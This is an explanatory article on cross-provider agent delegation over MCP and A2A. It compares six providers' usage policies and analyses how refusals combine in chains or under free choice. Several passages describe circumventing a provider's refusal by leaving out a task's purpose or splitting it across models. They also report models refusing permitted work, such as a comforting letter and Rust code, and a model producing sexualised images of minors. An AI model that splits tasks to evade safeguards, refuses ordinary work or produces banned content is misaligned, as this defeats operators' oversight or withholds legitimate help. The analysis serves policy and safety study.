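# Delegation between AI agents of different providers, and whose usage policy applies

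## What happens when an agent hands work to another company's model?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in several steps, using tools or other agents. An insurer's claims agent, for instance, might read a customer's letter, look up the insurance policy, ask another agent to extract the figures from scanned repair bills, and draft a reply. The provider is the company that offers the underlying model, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. The operator is the organisation that builds the agent on that model and runs it, here the insurer. An agent that passes on all or part of a task is the delegating agent, and the agent that takes the work is its subagent, whoever runs it. Each handover is a hop, and several hops in a row form a delegation chain.

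Delegation often stays within one provider. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, every worker is another Claude session, and Anthropic tells developers who want to use a different tool to connect it as an outside server. But Google based its agent protocol on the hypothesis that many businesses buy agents from several suppliers and want them to work together, according to Rao Surapaneni, a vice president at Google Cloud, in Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*. PostHog's *MCP leaderboard* lists which providers' models power the outside agents that query its analytics software. In one week, agents on Anthropic's models accounted for about 65% of that use, agents on OpenAI's for 32% and agents on xAI's for 2%.

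Each provider publishes a usage policy, its rules on what customers may do with its models, and these policies differ. A rule that applied when a task began may therefore no longer apply after two handoffs, and quite possibly nobody in the chain will notice.

### What limits an agent

The usage policy is only one of the limits on an agent in practice. The full set of limits, the agent's governing policy, has four layers: contract terms, trained behaviour, filters and the operator's instructions. These layers sit in different places, which matters when the agent hands a task to another company's model.

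A provider's usage policy is a contract that binds the companies that agree to it, whether or not the model has seen it. The operator accepts the policy when it opens an account, and the provider can warn it or cut off its access if it breaks the policy. A second company that receives work from the operator has not agreed to that contract, so it owes the first provider nothing unless the operator puts the same terms into its own contract with that company.

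Trained behaviour is what a model does and refuses to do because of its training. It is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so it is present wherever the model runs. When an agent hands a task to a different model, that model responds according to its own training.

Filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that inspect the text going into and out of the main model and block or flag some of it. They are part of the provider's service, so someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own machines gets the trained behaviour without the filters. A provider's filters inspect only the traffic that passes through that provider.

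The operator's instructions are partly text and partly code. The text states the model's job and what it must not do. The code controls which tools the model can use and which actions need a person's approval. The text is the only layer that can easily be passed along with a task, because an agent can copy instructions into the message that hands over the task, while the code stays on the operator's machines.

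Even then, someone has to include the instruction. Nous Research warns developers that a subagent in its Hermes Agent starts with a fresh conversation. It receives the goal and context that the parent agent writes for it and, in some cases, the project's instruction files, but not the user's earlier messages. Claude Code can start a "forked" subagent that inherits the whole conversation, but this copies one Claude session into another. Rules can also be lost between one company's products. Anthropic's Dispatch feature splits a job into smaller tasks and sends each to a suitable product. When it sends a coding task to a folder that Anthropic's Cowork product can also reach, the task does not use that folder's own permission rules or instruction file. There is therefore little reason to expect instructions to pass between companies automatically.

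### Three routes out of a provider

The simplest route is a direct call to an API, the connection through which software sends text to a model and gets an answer back. The insurer's developers write code that sends a document to another provider's model and passes the answer to the claims agent. The insurer holds accounts with both providers, has accepted both usage policies and writes the prompt itself. Its staff can repeat the stricter rule in that prompt, though they may forget to. The other two routes use open protocols, MCP and A2A, and place another company between the insurer and the second provider. That company holds the account with the second provider and decides what the second model reads.

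The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets an agent use tools and data on a server, such as a database or a design program. David Soria Parra pitched the idea to Justin Spahr-Summers in the summer of 2024, the two built it together, and Anthropic released it as open source that November. In December 2025 the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's developer kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, compared with more than 90 million in November 2025. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but actual use has also risen steeply. MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 reached 98 times their January level, according to the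 Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).

Calling an MCP tool can hand work to another provider's model if the server behind the tool runs one. The calling agent may not be able to tell, because it sends a tool name and arguments and gets back a result whether a database or a second language model produced it. Glama's *Task Agents*, an entry in a directory of MCP servers, describes a tool that starts an entire agent, using either Cursor's or Anthropic's command-line program depending on a configuration setting. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 950 servers in Claude's directory in July, any of which could in principle have a model behind it. The distinction between calling a tool and delegating to an agent is also becoming less clear. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude*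 (2026) describes Claude as able to work with a server "more like it works with another agent", which includes delegating to it.

A recent change to MCP makes this route more likely to cross between providers. The protocol's sampling feature lets a server that needs a language model use the client's. The work then runs on a model that the client's side has chosen, under a usage policy that side has accepted. The maintainers deprecated sampling in the July 2026 version of the standard. Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that they did so because sampling complicated trust boundaries and made servers harder to reason about, so servers should call model providers directly. Sampling will keep working for at least twelve months, but the maintainers advise against using it in anything new (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The security argument is reasonable, but the change also means that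 the tool's operator now picks the provider, and with it the usage policy, for any model calls made inside the tool.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for handing a task to another agent. Google announced it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into it in August 2025, and version 1.0, the first stable specification, came out in March 2026. On 17 August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which already hosted MCP. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built A2A into their cloud platforms. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations supported the protocol in April 2026, up from more than 50 at launch, and lists insurance among the industries that use it. That count covers organisations that back the standard,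 so it gives little idea of how often agents on different providers' models pass work to each other.

Some deployments are large. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes how Huawei uses A2A so that Celia, the assistant in its operating system, can hand long-running jobs to the agents inside individual apps. Tencent is connecting WeChat to phone makers' assistants in the same way.

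In an A2A exchange, the delegating agent first fetches the other agent's Agent Card, a JSON document in which that agent describes itself, its skills and how to authenticate to it. It then sends a message containing text, files or data. The remote agent either answers at once or opens a task with an identifier that the delegating agent can use to track it. The task's output comes back as an "artifact", such as a document. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) stresses that the protocol treats the remote agent as opaque, meaning that the client does not get access to its tools, memory, plan or model. An insurer can therefore hand over a customer's file without learning which provider's model will read it. Ghumare also expects A2A agents to call MCP servers as part of their work, so one delegation can easily turn into several.

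Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI back the Agentic AI Foundation, which has grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250, according to Axios. The foundation now hosts the formats agents use to exchange work, but each company still writes its own usage policy.

### An invented insurance claim

In a hypothetical case, an insurer runs a claims agent on a model from provider A, whose usage policy requires a person to review any claim before the insurer denies it. A customer claims for water damage. Over A2A, the claims agent sends the file to a document agent that company B runs on a model from provider B, and asks it to read the papers, work out whether the insurance covers the damage, and write to the customer. Provider B has no rule about human review. Company B's agent calls an MCP tool that judges from photographs what caused the damage, and the tool's operator sends the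 photographs to a model from provider C. That model identifies the cause as a slow leak, which the insurance excludes, and company B's agent writes a letter refusing the claim.

So who along the way has the review rule?

| Party | What it has to go on | Does it have the review rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider A | Its own policy, and the claims agent's traffic | Yes, but it does not see what happens after the first hop |
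| Insurer | Its contract with provider A | Yes |
| Claims agent | Its training and the insurer's instructions | Only if the insurer wrote the rule in, or training happens to produce the same behaviour |
| Company B and its agent | The A2A message and the file | Only if the message, or a contract with the insurer, includes it |
| Provider B | The text that company B's agent processes | Only as a line in that text, if it is there at all |
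| The tool's operator | The arguments of one tool call | Only if company B's agent passes it on |
| Provider C | The tool operator's prompt | Only if the operator passes it on again |

Most of the entries in the last column depend on someone earlier in the chain passing the rule along, so one omission loses it for everyone downstream. MCP's design makes an omission likely when the work is passed to a tool. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server receives only the context it needs, and the full conversation stays with the application that called it. This protects privacy, because a tool that examines photographs of a ceiling doesn't need the customer's bank details. But a rule about what may be done with the tool's answer will also seem unnecessary for the tool to have.

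Provider B's filters probably won't catch the problem either, because they inspect text and provider A's rule concerns a procedure. The letter of refusal would read the same whether or not an experienced claims handler had checked it first. To apply the rule, a party has to know that it exists and whether the review took place, and in this chain only the insurer is well placed to know both.

Whether the rule needs to be passed on therefore depends on who sends the letter to the customer. If company B's agent returns the letter to the insurer as a draft, a claims handler can still review it, so company B's agent does not need to know the rule. If company B's agent sends the letter straight to the customer, the rule can have an effect only if that agent received it with the task. If it did not, the insurer has broken its agreement with provider A through an agent it does not run, even though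 company B has broken none of provider B's rules. The insurer may not find out until the customer complains.

### Limits, identity, proof and a stop order

If the insurer had written the review rule into its message, it would have sent a limit along with the task. Limits are probably the easiest thing to send, because they can be plain text. Company B's agent would still have to decide how much weight to give that text, which depends in part on whose text it is. The message might come from a claims handler with authority over this file, or from someone who has stolen the insurer's credentials. The identity of whoever started the task has to be sent separately. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, report that when they put their own agents behind A2A, the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking.

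Before handing over a customer's file, the insurer might want evidence of which model will read it and which rules that model works under. Company B would have to supply that evidence, and its word alone is not quite enough. Even the simpler fact of which model an agent runs on is usually taken on trust. For its leaderboard, PostHog relies on what agents report about themselves, except for OpenAI's Codex, which sends the model's name in its request metadata.

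The insurer may also want to cancel all work on a file, for example because a claims handler notices that the wrong one went out. The stop order has to reach company B's agent, and then the tool's operator, while they are still working, and both have to act on it. For long-running MCP tasks, Jaiswal describes cancellation as cooperative, meaning that the server honours a request to cancel when it can. Even if company B accepts the review rule, confirms who set it and proves which model it runs, the photographs could still be on their way to provider C.

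## How do providers' usage policies differ?

In the insurance example, provider A requires a person to review a refusal and provider B has no such rule. Real providers differ less on insurance. Of the six in the tables below, only Mistral AI has no rule on automated decisions about people. The six differ more on military work, erotica and election campaigning, and which provider is strictest depends on the subject.

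### The rules now in force

Most of the policies date from 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an entry from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed eight days later. xAI, which makes the Grok models, now publishes its rules as SpaceXSI, whose *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) dates from 14 August. The Chinese provider DeepSeek has two documents. Its *Terms of Use* (2026), last updated in March, covers every user, and its *Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 29 April, adds duties for developers. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the oldest and was last changed in December 2024.

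Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025), which took effect on 28 November 2025, covers only Mistral's own platform, not its open models or models that run on a customer's or partner's machines. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Usage Policy* quotes a clause on malware that the 2025 version lacks, so Mistral has probably revised the policy since.

Meta attaches rules to the models it lets people download. Under the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, users agree not to use the model, or allow others to use it, for purposes such as terrorism or the exploitation of children. The *Llama 3.1 Acceptable Use Policy* also forbids users to pass off output as human work and requires them to warn end users of known dangers. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites researchers and government agencies to contact it if the policy prohibits what they want to do. A separate acceptable use policy covers customers who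 use Meta's models through its API. ConductAtlas compared the July and August 2026 versions of the API terms and found that Meta had extended customers' responsibility from the model's output to any actions taken on their behalf.

The first table covers four subjects that the other six providers handle mainly with bans. "No specific rule" means that only general bans, such as those on illegal use, could apply.

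| Provider | Surveillance and biometrics | Weapons and military use | Politics | Sexual content about adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bans tracking people without consent, including by facial recognition | Bans designing or operating weapons | Bans deception and voter suppression; no ban on open campaigning | Bans it, including erotic chat |
| OpenAI | Bans real-time biometric identification in public, and face databases without consent | Bans weapons work; other national security use needs approval | Bans campaigning and lobbying | Bans sexual violence and non-consensual content; no general ban |
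| Google | Bans tracking or monitoring people without consent | No specific rule | Bans deceptive claims about democratic processes | Bans pornography |
| SpaceXSI | Bans stalking and privacy violations; no biometric rule | Bans developing weapons of mass destruction; no general military rule | No specific rule | Bans sexualised images of real people; no general ban |
| Mistral AI | Bans privacy violations; no biometric rule | Bans content on weapons development and warfare | Bans misinformation that undermines a political process | Bans intimate images without consent; no general ban |
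| DeepSeek | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | Bans it, including sexual chatbots |

Small differences in wording can determine whether a policy allows a particular use. OpenAI bans real-time biometric identification in public places. Anthropic bans tracking people without consent, whether live or "through analysis of previously collected data". A security firm that searches last month's camera footage for someone's face without their consent clearly breaks Anthropic's rule. OpenAI's real-time ban wouldn't cover that search, though its more general privacy rules might. For software that guesses people's emotions, Anthropic's ban applies everywhere except for medical or safety reasons, while OpenAI's covers workplaces and schools.

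OpenAI's policy on politics is stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI bans campaigning and lobbying altogether. Anthropic's rules target deception, such as automated calls that hide their artificial origin, so an agency could use Claude to write honest speeches for a candidate.

Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid weapons work, but both make some allowances for governments. Anthropic may sign contracts with certain government customers that adapt its restrictions to their public mission and legal authority. OpenAI reviews and approves national security and intelligence uses, and the November 2026 version of its policy added law enforcement uses. OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships* rules out mass domestic surveillance and use-of-force decisions made without appropriate human judgment. Two customers of the same provider may therefore work under different rules.

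Google's policy has no clause on military use. The company has also dropped a commitment not to design or deploy AI for weapons or surveillance, as TechYes' *Google ai principles weapons surveillance* reports.

### Bans and conditions

Usage policies prohibit some uses regardless of who asks or how careful they are. They allow others on conditions, such as a person reviewing the result first or the owner of a computer system agreeing to a security test. Providers mostly prohibit erotica, and mostly set conditions on decisions about people.

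| Provider | Security research | Decisions about people | Telling people that they are dealing with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Allows it with the system owner's authorisation | Requires review by a qualified person in 11 areas, including insurance | Required for advice and decisions in those areas, and for consumer chatbots |
| OpenAI | Bans breaching another's system; no stated exception for authorised tests | Requires human review of high-stakes actions | No general duty; bans deceit and impersonation |
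| Google | Bans malware and phishing; may make exceptions for science | Requires human supervision if the decision harms someone's rights | Bans claiming, in order to deceive, that a human alone made something |
| SpaceXSI | Bans hacking; no stated exception for authorised tests | Bans high-stakes automated decisions; no stated exception for human review | Requires openness about the use of AI |
| Mistral AI | No specific rule in the 2025 text; later wording bans malware and exploiting vulnerabilities | No rule on decisions; bans professional advice without proper qualification | No general duty; bans impersonation |
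| DeepSeek | Bans probing for vulnerabilities without permission | Requires human review | Required when publishing output; developers must also tell end users |

A prohibition can be lost when an agent delegates to another provider's agent, because the second provider has no matching ban. For example, an agent on Claude that is helping a novelist might hand a chapter to a subagent on Grok, which then writes an explicit scene between two fictional adults. SpaceXSI has no general ban on such scenes. But if the scene comes back to the first agent as text, Anthropic's filters have a chance to catch it, because the breach is visible in the text.

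The result often doesn't show that a condition was missed. The letter of refusal doesn't show that nobody reviewed it, and instructions for attacking a login page don't show whether the site's owner agreed to a test. A condition can also go unmet because each side assumes the other has dealt with it. The insurer might assume that company B reviews the letters, while company B assumes that the insurer has already decided the claim.

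Some prohibitions are hard to spot because they depend on purpose. Sorting a list of addresses by age and district, for example, falls under OpenAI's ban only if a political campaign will use the result. When an agent splits a job among subagents, it can easily leave the purpose out of their instructions. The subagents can then produce a combined result that several of their providers forbid, even though each provider allows its own subagent's task.

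Anthropic's review rule is also difficult to pass on because its scope depends on how the output is later used. The rule does not cover internal research, summaries or analysis that stop short of the final recommendation, or carrying out a decision that a person has already made. In the insurance example, the tool that assesses the photographs does internal analysis if a claims handler weighs its answer, but it comes close to deciding the claim if company B's agent turns the answer straight into a letter of refusal. The tool's operator receives the same photographs either way, so it cannot tell which case applies.

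Providers also grant some customers exceptions to their usual restrictions. OpenAI's exceptions apply only to the approved partner, use and conditions. Anthropic lets security researchers apply for adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program. Neither kind of approval carries over to a subagent running on another provider's model, so that model could refuse a delegated task that the first provider had agreed to allow.

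### Why no provider is the most permissive

One policy is stricter than another if it forbids everything the other forbids and something more. This definition gives only a partial order, in which most of these providers' policies cannot be ranked against each other. OpenAI bans campaigning that Anthropic permits, and Anthropic bans erotica that OpenAI does not. Mistral bars military content and has no general ban on erotica, while DeepSeek bans erotica and has no rule on military use. Anthropic and Google come closest to having a ranking, since Anthropic's rules are at least as strict as Google's on nearly every subject in the tables.

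The policies also differ in less prominent rules. Of the six providers, only OpenAI names real-money gambling as a banned use, only Mistral names Holocaust denial, and only DeepSeek bans "vulgar" content. DeepSeek also lets customers train other models on its output, including by distillation (teaching one model to imitate another). Anthropic forbids customers to train an AI model on Claude's output without permission. OpenAI, SpaceXSI and Meta restrict training that would produce a competitor.

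xAI is the obvious candidate for the most permissive provider. It has no general ban on military use, campaigning or erotica. Yet SpaceXSI lists high-stakes automated decisions among its banned uses, insurance included, without the exception for human review found in the policies of OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. A strict reader could conclude that Grok may not help to decide an insurance claim at all. A more lenient reader would reply that once a person has reviewed a decision, it is no longer automated. The lenient reading seems more natural, but the text leaves room for both. On automated decisions, Mistral has the loosest written rules of the six, and Mistral is among the stricter providers on military use. A customer looking for the loosest provider would have to name the task first.

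Which provider is stricter can depend on the outcome of the decision. When an insurer refuses a claim, Anthropic requires more than OpenAI does: the reviewer must have the training or experience to judge the output, and the customer must be told that AI was involved. When the insurer pays a claim in full, Anthropic drops the review requirement wherever the law allows. A partial payment still needs review because it is not wholly favourable. Google's condition also covers only decisions that harm someone's rights. OpenAI and DeepSeek make no exception for favourable decisions. An insurer could therefore let an agent running on Claude pay small claims in full automatically, but break OpenAI's rules by moving the same process to GPT.

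The lack of a specific rule against a use doesn't necessarily mean that a provider allows it. All six providers forbid illegal use, and DeepSeek bars uses with seriously harmful effects on health, society or the economy, which could cover much military work. Google, on the other hand, may allow an exception to its rules where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. The written rules therefore only approximate how a provider would rule on a real case.

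### What models refuse in practice

The models' behavior may differ from the policies. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) put the same requests to twelve models: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. To get requests with no easy answer, the team, which included researchers at Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab, drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that earlier work had found in Claude's conversations. They then had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a manager wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs.

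This produced more than 410,000 requests, from which the team selected about 300,000 that were sufficiently different from one another. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it. An automated process then matched each model's answer to a point on the scale. The team measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the models' scores, using whichever of the two values gave the larger spread. They counted a standard deviation of 1.5 or more as high disagreement, which guarantees that at least two models' scores were three or more points apart.

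At least one pair of models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of the requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. These numbers are a poor guide to everyday work, because the requests were chosen to provoke disagreement. Claude models also wrote about two thirds of the requests and all of the scales, which might have affected the results. Still, the study gives a good idea of how much the answer to a difficult request can depend on the model.

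Much of the disagreement was between models from the same provider. After removing similar requests, Zhang and colleagues were left with 26,295 on which OpenAI's five models disagreed strongly and 20,790 on which Anthropic's five did. Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet alone accounted for 9,245. A provider's usage policy does not normally change with the model, so these differences must come from training, filters or chance. An operator that switches to a cheaper model from the same provider could therefore change what its agent refuses, even though the written rules stay the same.

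The models in the study did broadly follow the policies. They refused requests on the sensitive topics that providers single out more often than they refused other requests. For example, all six providers in the tables ban the sexual exploitation of children, and the models refused more often when a request carried a risk of child grooming.

OpenAI's o3 gave the most outright refusals, often in a single sentence, while Claude models tended to explain their refusals or suggest an alternative. An explained refusal is more useful to a delegating agent, which can then tell its operator what went wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully complied with less than 10% of the requests in the high-disagreement set. OpenAI's models were especially likely to refuse outright on chemical risks, and Claude 4 Opus on biological ones.

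The team attribute the pattern in Claude 4 Opus to a filter Anthropic had added to it. The filter also blocked a request for a study plan in synthetic biology, which Anthropic's ban on biological weapons does not cover. In its current policy, Anthropic acknowledges that a block does not by itself mean the user broke a rule. Several larger models also refused to write code using "unsafe" types in Rust, a standard feature of the language, while smaller models from the same companies treated the request as harmless.

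Other refusals had little to do with any policy. Three Claude models declined to write a comforting letter in the voice of a user's dead father, although no provider's rules forbid it. Three older Claude models also declined to simply hand over code for a student's programming assignment. Anthropic's ban on submitting AI-assisted work without permission or attribution might apply here, but OpenAI also bans academic dishonesty, and its models responded very differently.

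In other cases, models did things that the policies appear to restrict. When an undecided voter asked which presidential candidate to choose and wanted one-sided reasons, GPT-4.1 recommended Joe Biden and Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris, unlike nearly all the other models. From the policy texts, one might have expected OpenAI's model to be among the most cautious on this subject. But a voter asking for advice is not obviously campaigning, so these answers may not have breached the policies. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, and most of the policies have changed since.

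The clearest gap between policy and model behaviour concerned a condition in an earlier version of OpenAI's *Usage policies*, which prohibited tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. A 30-year-old with $20,000 asked for a dated list of exactly which investments to buy and sell, and OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 supplied one. When the policy's wording attracted attention in late 2025, Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, replied that "Model behavior remains unchanged", according to Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Clears the Air*. The current version is clearer about who is responsible. It applies to people who build or offer tools that advise others, and OpenAI expects those businesses to involve the professional. The model cannot reliably check that they have, and will often answer anyway.

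Differences between usage policies matter for delegation because a subagent's refusal is sometimes the only sign that a task violates a policy. If the task involves a well-known danger that policies prohibit, such as biological weapons, a model from another provider has a fair chance of refusing too. But if the task only fails to meet a condition, such as professional review, the delegating agent should not expect that model to object.

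Even a firm prohibition may not stop a model from producing the banned content. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that in the first days of January 2026, Grok created sexualised images of minors on X in response to users' prompts, in apparent violation of xAI's policy. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that two weeks later the company added technical measures to stop Grok's account on X from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing. These measures changed the software, not the policy's existing ban on sexualising children.

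Companies may also have internal rules that differ from what they publish. *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, a Reuters investigation carried by Dawn, describes a document of more than 200 pages that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved for the company's own chatbots. The document permitted the chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. Meta confirmed that it was authentic and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. An outside operator choosing a subagent would not normally see such a document.

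Models can interpret the same written rules differently, so sending the rules along with a task would only partly help. Zhang and colleagues gave three models the full text of OpenAI's model specification, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and had them judge 5,000 answers against it. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers as breaches or unclear cases, compared with 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 35.5% for o3. Any two judges agreed on roughly 68% to 77% of the answers. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.42.

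One of the disputed answers used an invented example to explain how a bank might assess the risk of a loan. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted it because it was educational and revealed no bank's real method. OpenAI's o3 classed it as financial advice and judged it a policy violation because it contained no disclaimer and did not recommend consulting a qualified adviser.

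## Can one provider's refusal be undone by choosing another?

When one provider's model refuses a task, the operator can try another provider's. The first refusal still stops the task if the operator has arranged its agents so that any one of them can block it, but some other arrangements let the operator bypass the agent that refused.

### Vetoes and free choice

Let R_p be the set of tasks that provider p refuses, whether because of its usage policy, its model's training or its filters. Suppose a task passes down a delegation chain in which every agent sees the whole task and any agent can stop it by refusing. With two providers, A and B, the chain refuses every task that at least one of them refuses, which is the set R_A ∪ R_B. Such a chain is at least as strict as its strictest member, and stricter than every member unless one provider already refuses everything the others refuse.

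Now suppose the delegating agent needs only one provider and may pick any that can do the work. A task fails only if all of them refuse it, so the system refuses only the tasks in the intersection, R_A ∩ R_B.

Roughly, Anthropic's usage policy prohibits writing erotic stories and designing weapons, and OpenAI's prohibits designing weapons and writing campaign speeches.

| Task | Provider A | Provider B | If any agent may refuse | If the customer picks the provider |
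|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses | Accepts | Fails | B does it |
| 2 | Refuses | Refuses | Fails | Fails |
| 3 | Accepts | Refuses | Fails | A does it |

If the customer can choose a provider for each task, only task 2 is refused, so the combined effect is looser than either provider's policy. The customer needs only one willing provider for each task, and it can be a different one each time.

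Adding a provider can only enlarge the union of refusals (the tasks at least one provider refuses) and shrink the intersection (the tasks they all refuse). If a provider C refuses only task 3, a chain of all three providers still refuses tasks 1, 2 and 3, but a customer who may choose among the providers can get all three tasks done. One new provider can therefore undo a refusal that every existing provider shares.

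Real refusals are less consistent, because models misjudge requests. If each of five providers refuses a certain request 90% of the time, independently of the others, a chain in which all five must accept it lets the request through about once in 100,000 attempts. If the customer can try the five in turn, at least one accepts 41% of the time (1 − 0.9^5). Independence is a strong assumption, though, because providers watch for many of the same dangers. If they all failed to refuse exactly the same requests, both figures would be 10%.

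### Cutting a task into parts

Switching to a provider that allows a task helps only if that provider's model can do it. Let C_p be the set of tasks that provider p's model can do well enough for the customer. A task fails when every provider p either refuses it or has a model that can't do it well enough, meaning the task is not in C_p. If only A's model can write a decent story, switching to B doesn't undo A's refusal of task 1, even though B allows the task.

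Agents often delegate a job in parts. Suppose every part is necessary and each can go to a different provider. The job can then go ahead despite refusals, as long as each part has at least one provider able and willing to do it. If the job can be divided in several ways, only one of those divisions has to meet this condition.

A provider can also refuse only what it recognises. R_p is a set of requests as they arrive, which may look different from the customer's intended task. If a political campaign's agent has OpenAI's model sort voters' addresses without mentioning the purpose, and then has Claude write honest letters to those voters, neither model has an obvious reason to refuse, even though OpenAI's model has helped with a job that OpenAI forbids.

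An agent may leave out the purpose of a task by accident, but people can also split up a job deliberately. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can misuse a combination of models even when each model is safe on its own.

In later work, Zhang and colleagues found that twelve models often disagreed on difficult requests. They did not test misuse, and two models can disagree without either refusing. Even so, the models disagreed often enough that the set of requests all twelve would refuse is probably much smaller than the set at least one would refuse.

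### When the strictest provider still sets the limit

If only one provider's model can do a part of the job, choosing another provider cannot undo its refusal. The set of requests that every capable provider refuses is then that provider's own set of refusals. This protection lasts only as long as the provider's lead, and it helps only if the provider recognises what the part is for.

The strict provider's refusals also hold if the whole job has to pass through its model. In the insurance example, suppose the claims agent on provider A's model must read every letter before it goes out. The system then refuses everything in R_A that is visible in the finished work, whatever the subagents' providers allow. A model at the top of the chain receives the goal and the result, while one at the bottom receives only a fragment. The operator usually decides which model goes where, so it can put a permissive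 provider's model at the top and send the strict provider's model only pieces that look harmless.

A platform that hosts several providers' models can add refusals of its own. If the platform refuses the set R_0, a customer choosing among its models is still refused everything in R_0 ∪ (R_A ∩ R_B). The customer can get around R_0 by leaving the platform but not by changing models.

A customer will move a refused task to another provider only if the task is worth more to them than the effort and expense of moving it. Customers will therefore often drop minor tasks after a refusal. They are most likely to switch providers for the tasks they want done most, and these may well include the ones the provider cares most about refusing.

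### Refusal as a public good

Economists have studied similar arrangements in the theory of public goods, such as flood protection, which benefit people whether or not they helped to provide them. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount X a community gets need not be the sum of its members' contributions x_i. It is the smallest contribution under a "weakest-link" rule, X = min(x_i), and the largest under a "best-shot" rule, X = max(x_i).

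Treat caution about a harmful task as the public good, and let x_i be how reliably provider i refuses that task. Free choice is then the weakest-link case, because the customer can go to the least cautious provider. A chain in which any agent may refuse is the best-shot case, because one refusal is enough. (The names are confusing here, since the literal chain is the one that does not follow the weakest-link rule.)

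Hirshleifer showed that voluntary contributions fall less far short of the efficient level under the weakest-link rule, where the smallest contribution sets the total, than when contributions are simply added together. They fall further short under the best-shot rule, where the largest contribution sets the total. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this in experiments. Someone who contributes too little under the weakest-link rule may lower the total for everyone, including themselves, while under the best-shot rule each person can leave the work to whoever is doing the most.

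Hirshleifer's correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985) works through a two-person case in which one person will contribute only up to a maximum, however much the other gives, and the other gains nothing by going beyond it. The less willing person sets the level. By the same logic, a provider that keeps refusing a task after a rival has accepted it loses the business and prevents nothing. It may have other reasons to refuse, such as legal liability or its own principles, but the theory gives no reason to expect it to keep refusing just to prevent the task.

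Providers in a chain with vetoes may free ride. Each may skip an expensive check, assuming another will do it, as the insurer and company B could with the review of a refusal letter. The chain will therefore refuse at most the union of what its providers would each refuse, and it may refuse much less.

Hirshleifer also described cases between the simple sum and the weakest link, in which the smallest contribution counts most and larger ones count progressively less. Markets with switching costs are probably closer to these cases. Some customers take a refused task elsewhere and others give up, so the stricter providers keep some of their influence.

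### The unilateralist's curse

Free choice of provider would let some harmful tasks through even if every provider had the same rule and applied it in good faith. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can act alone, but each wants to act only if the action would be good for everyone. Each member estimates the action's value with some random error. If the action is harmful, it will still happen if just one member overestimates its value enough to go ahead, and a larger group is more likely to contain such a member.

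Let V* be the action's true value and F(x) the probability that a member's error in estimating it is at most x. A member correctly declines a harmful action with probability F(−V*). If the errors of N members are independent, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − F(−V*)^N. When V* = −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, this probability is 16% for one member, about 50% for four and 58% for five. If the members are providers, then on the same assumptions a customer with five to choose from will more often than not find one that misjudges the task.

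The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block something good. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, whose five permanent members each have a veto. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed. If a task has a value of +1 and passes through a chain of five providers, each with a veto, there is a 58% chance that at least one wrongly refuses it. The union of their refusals protects against harmful tasks but also blocks many useful ones.

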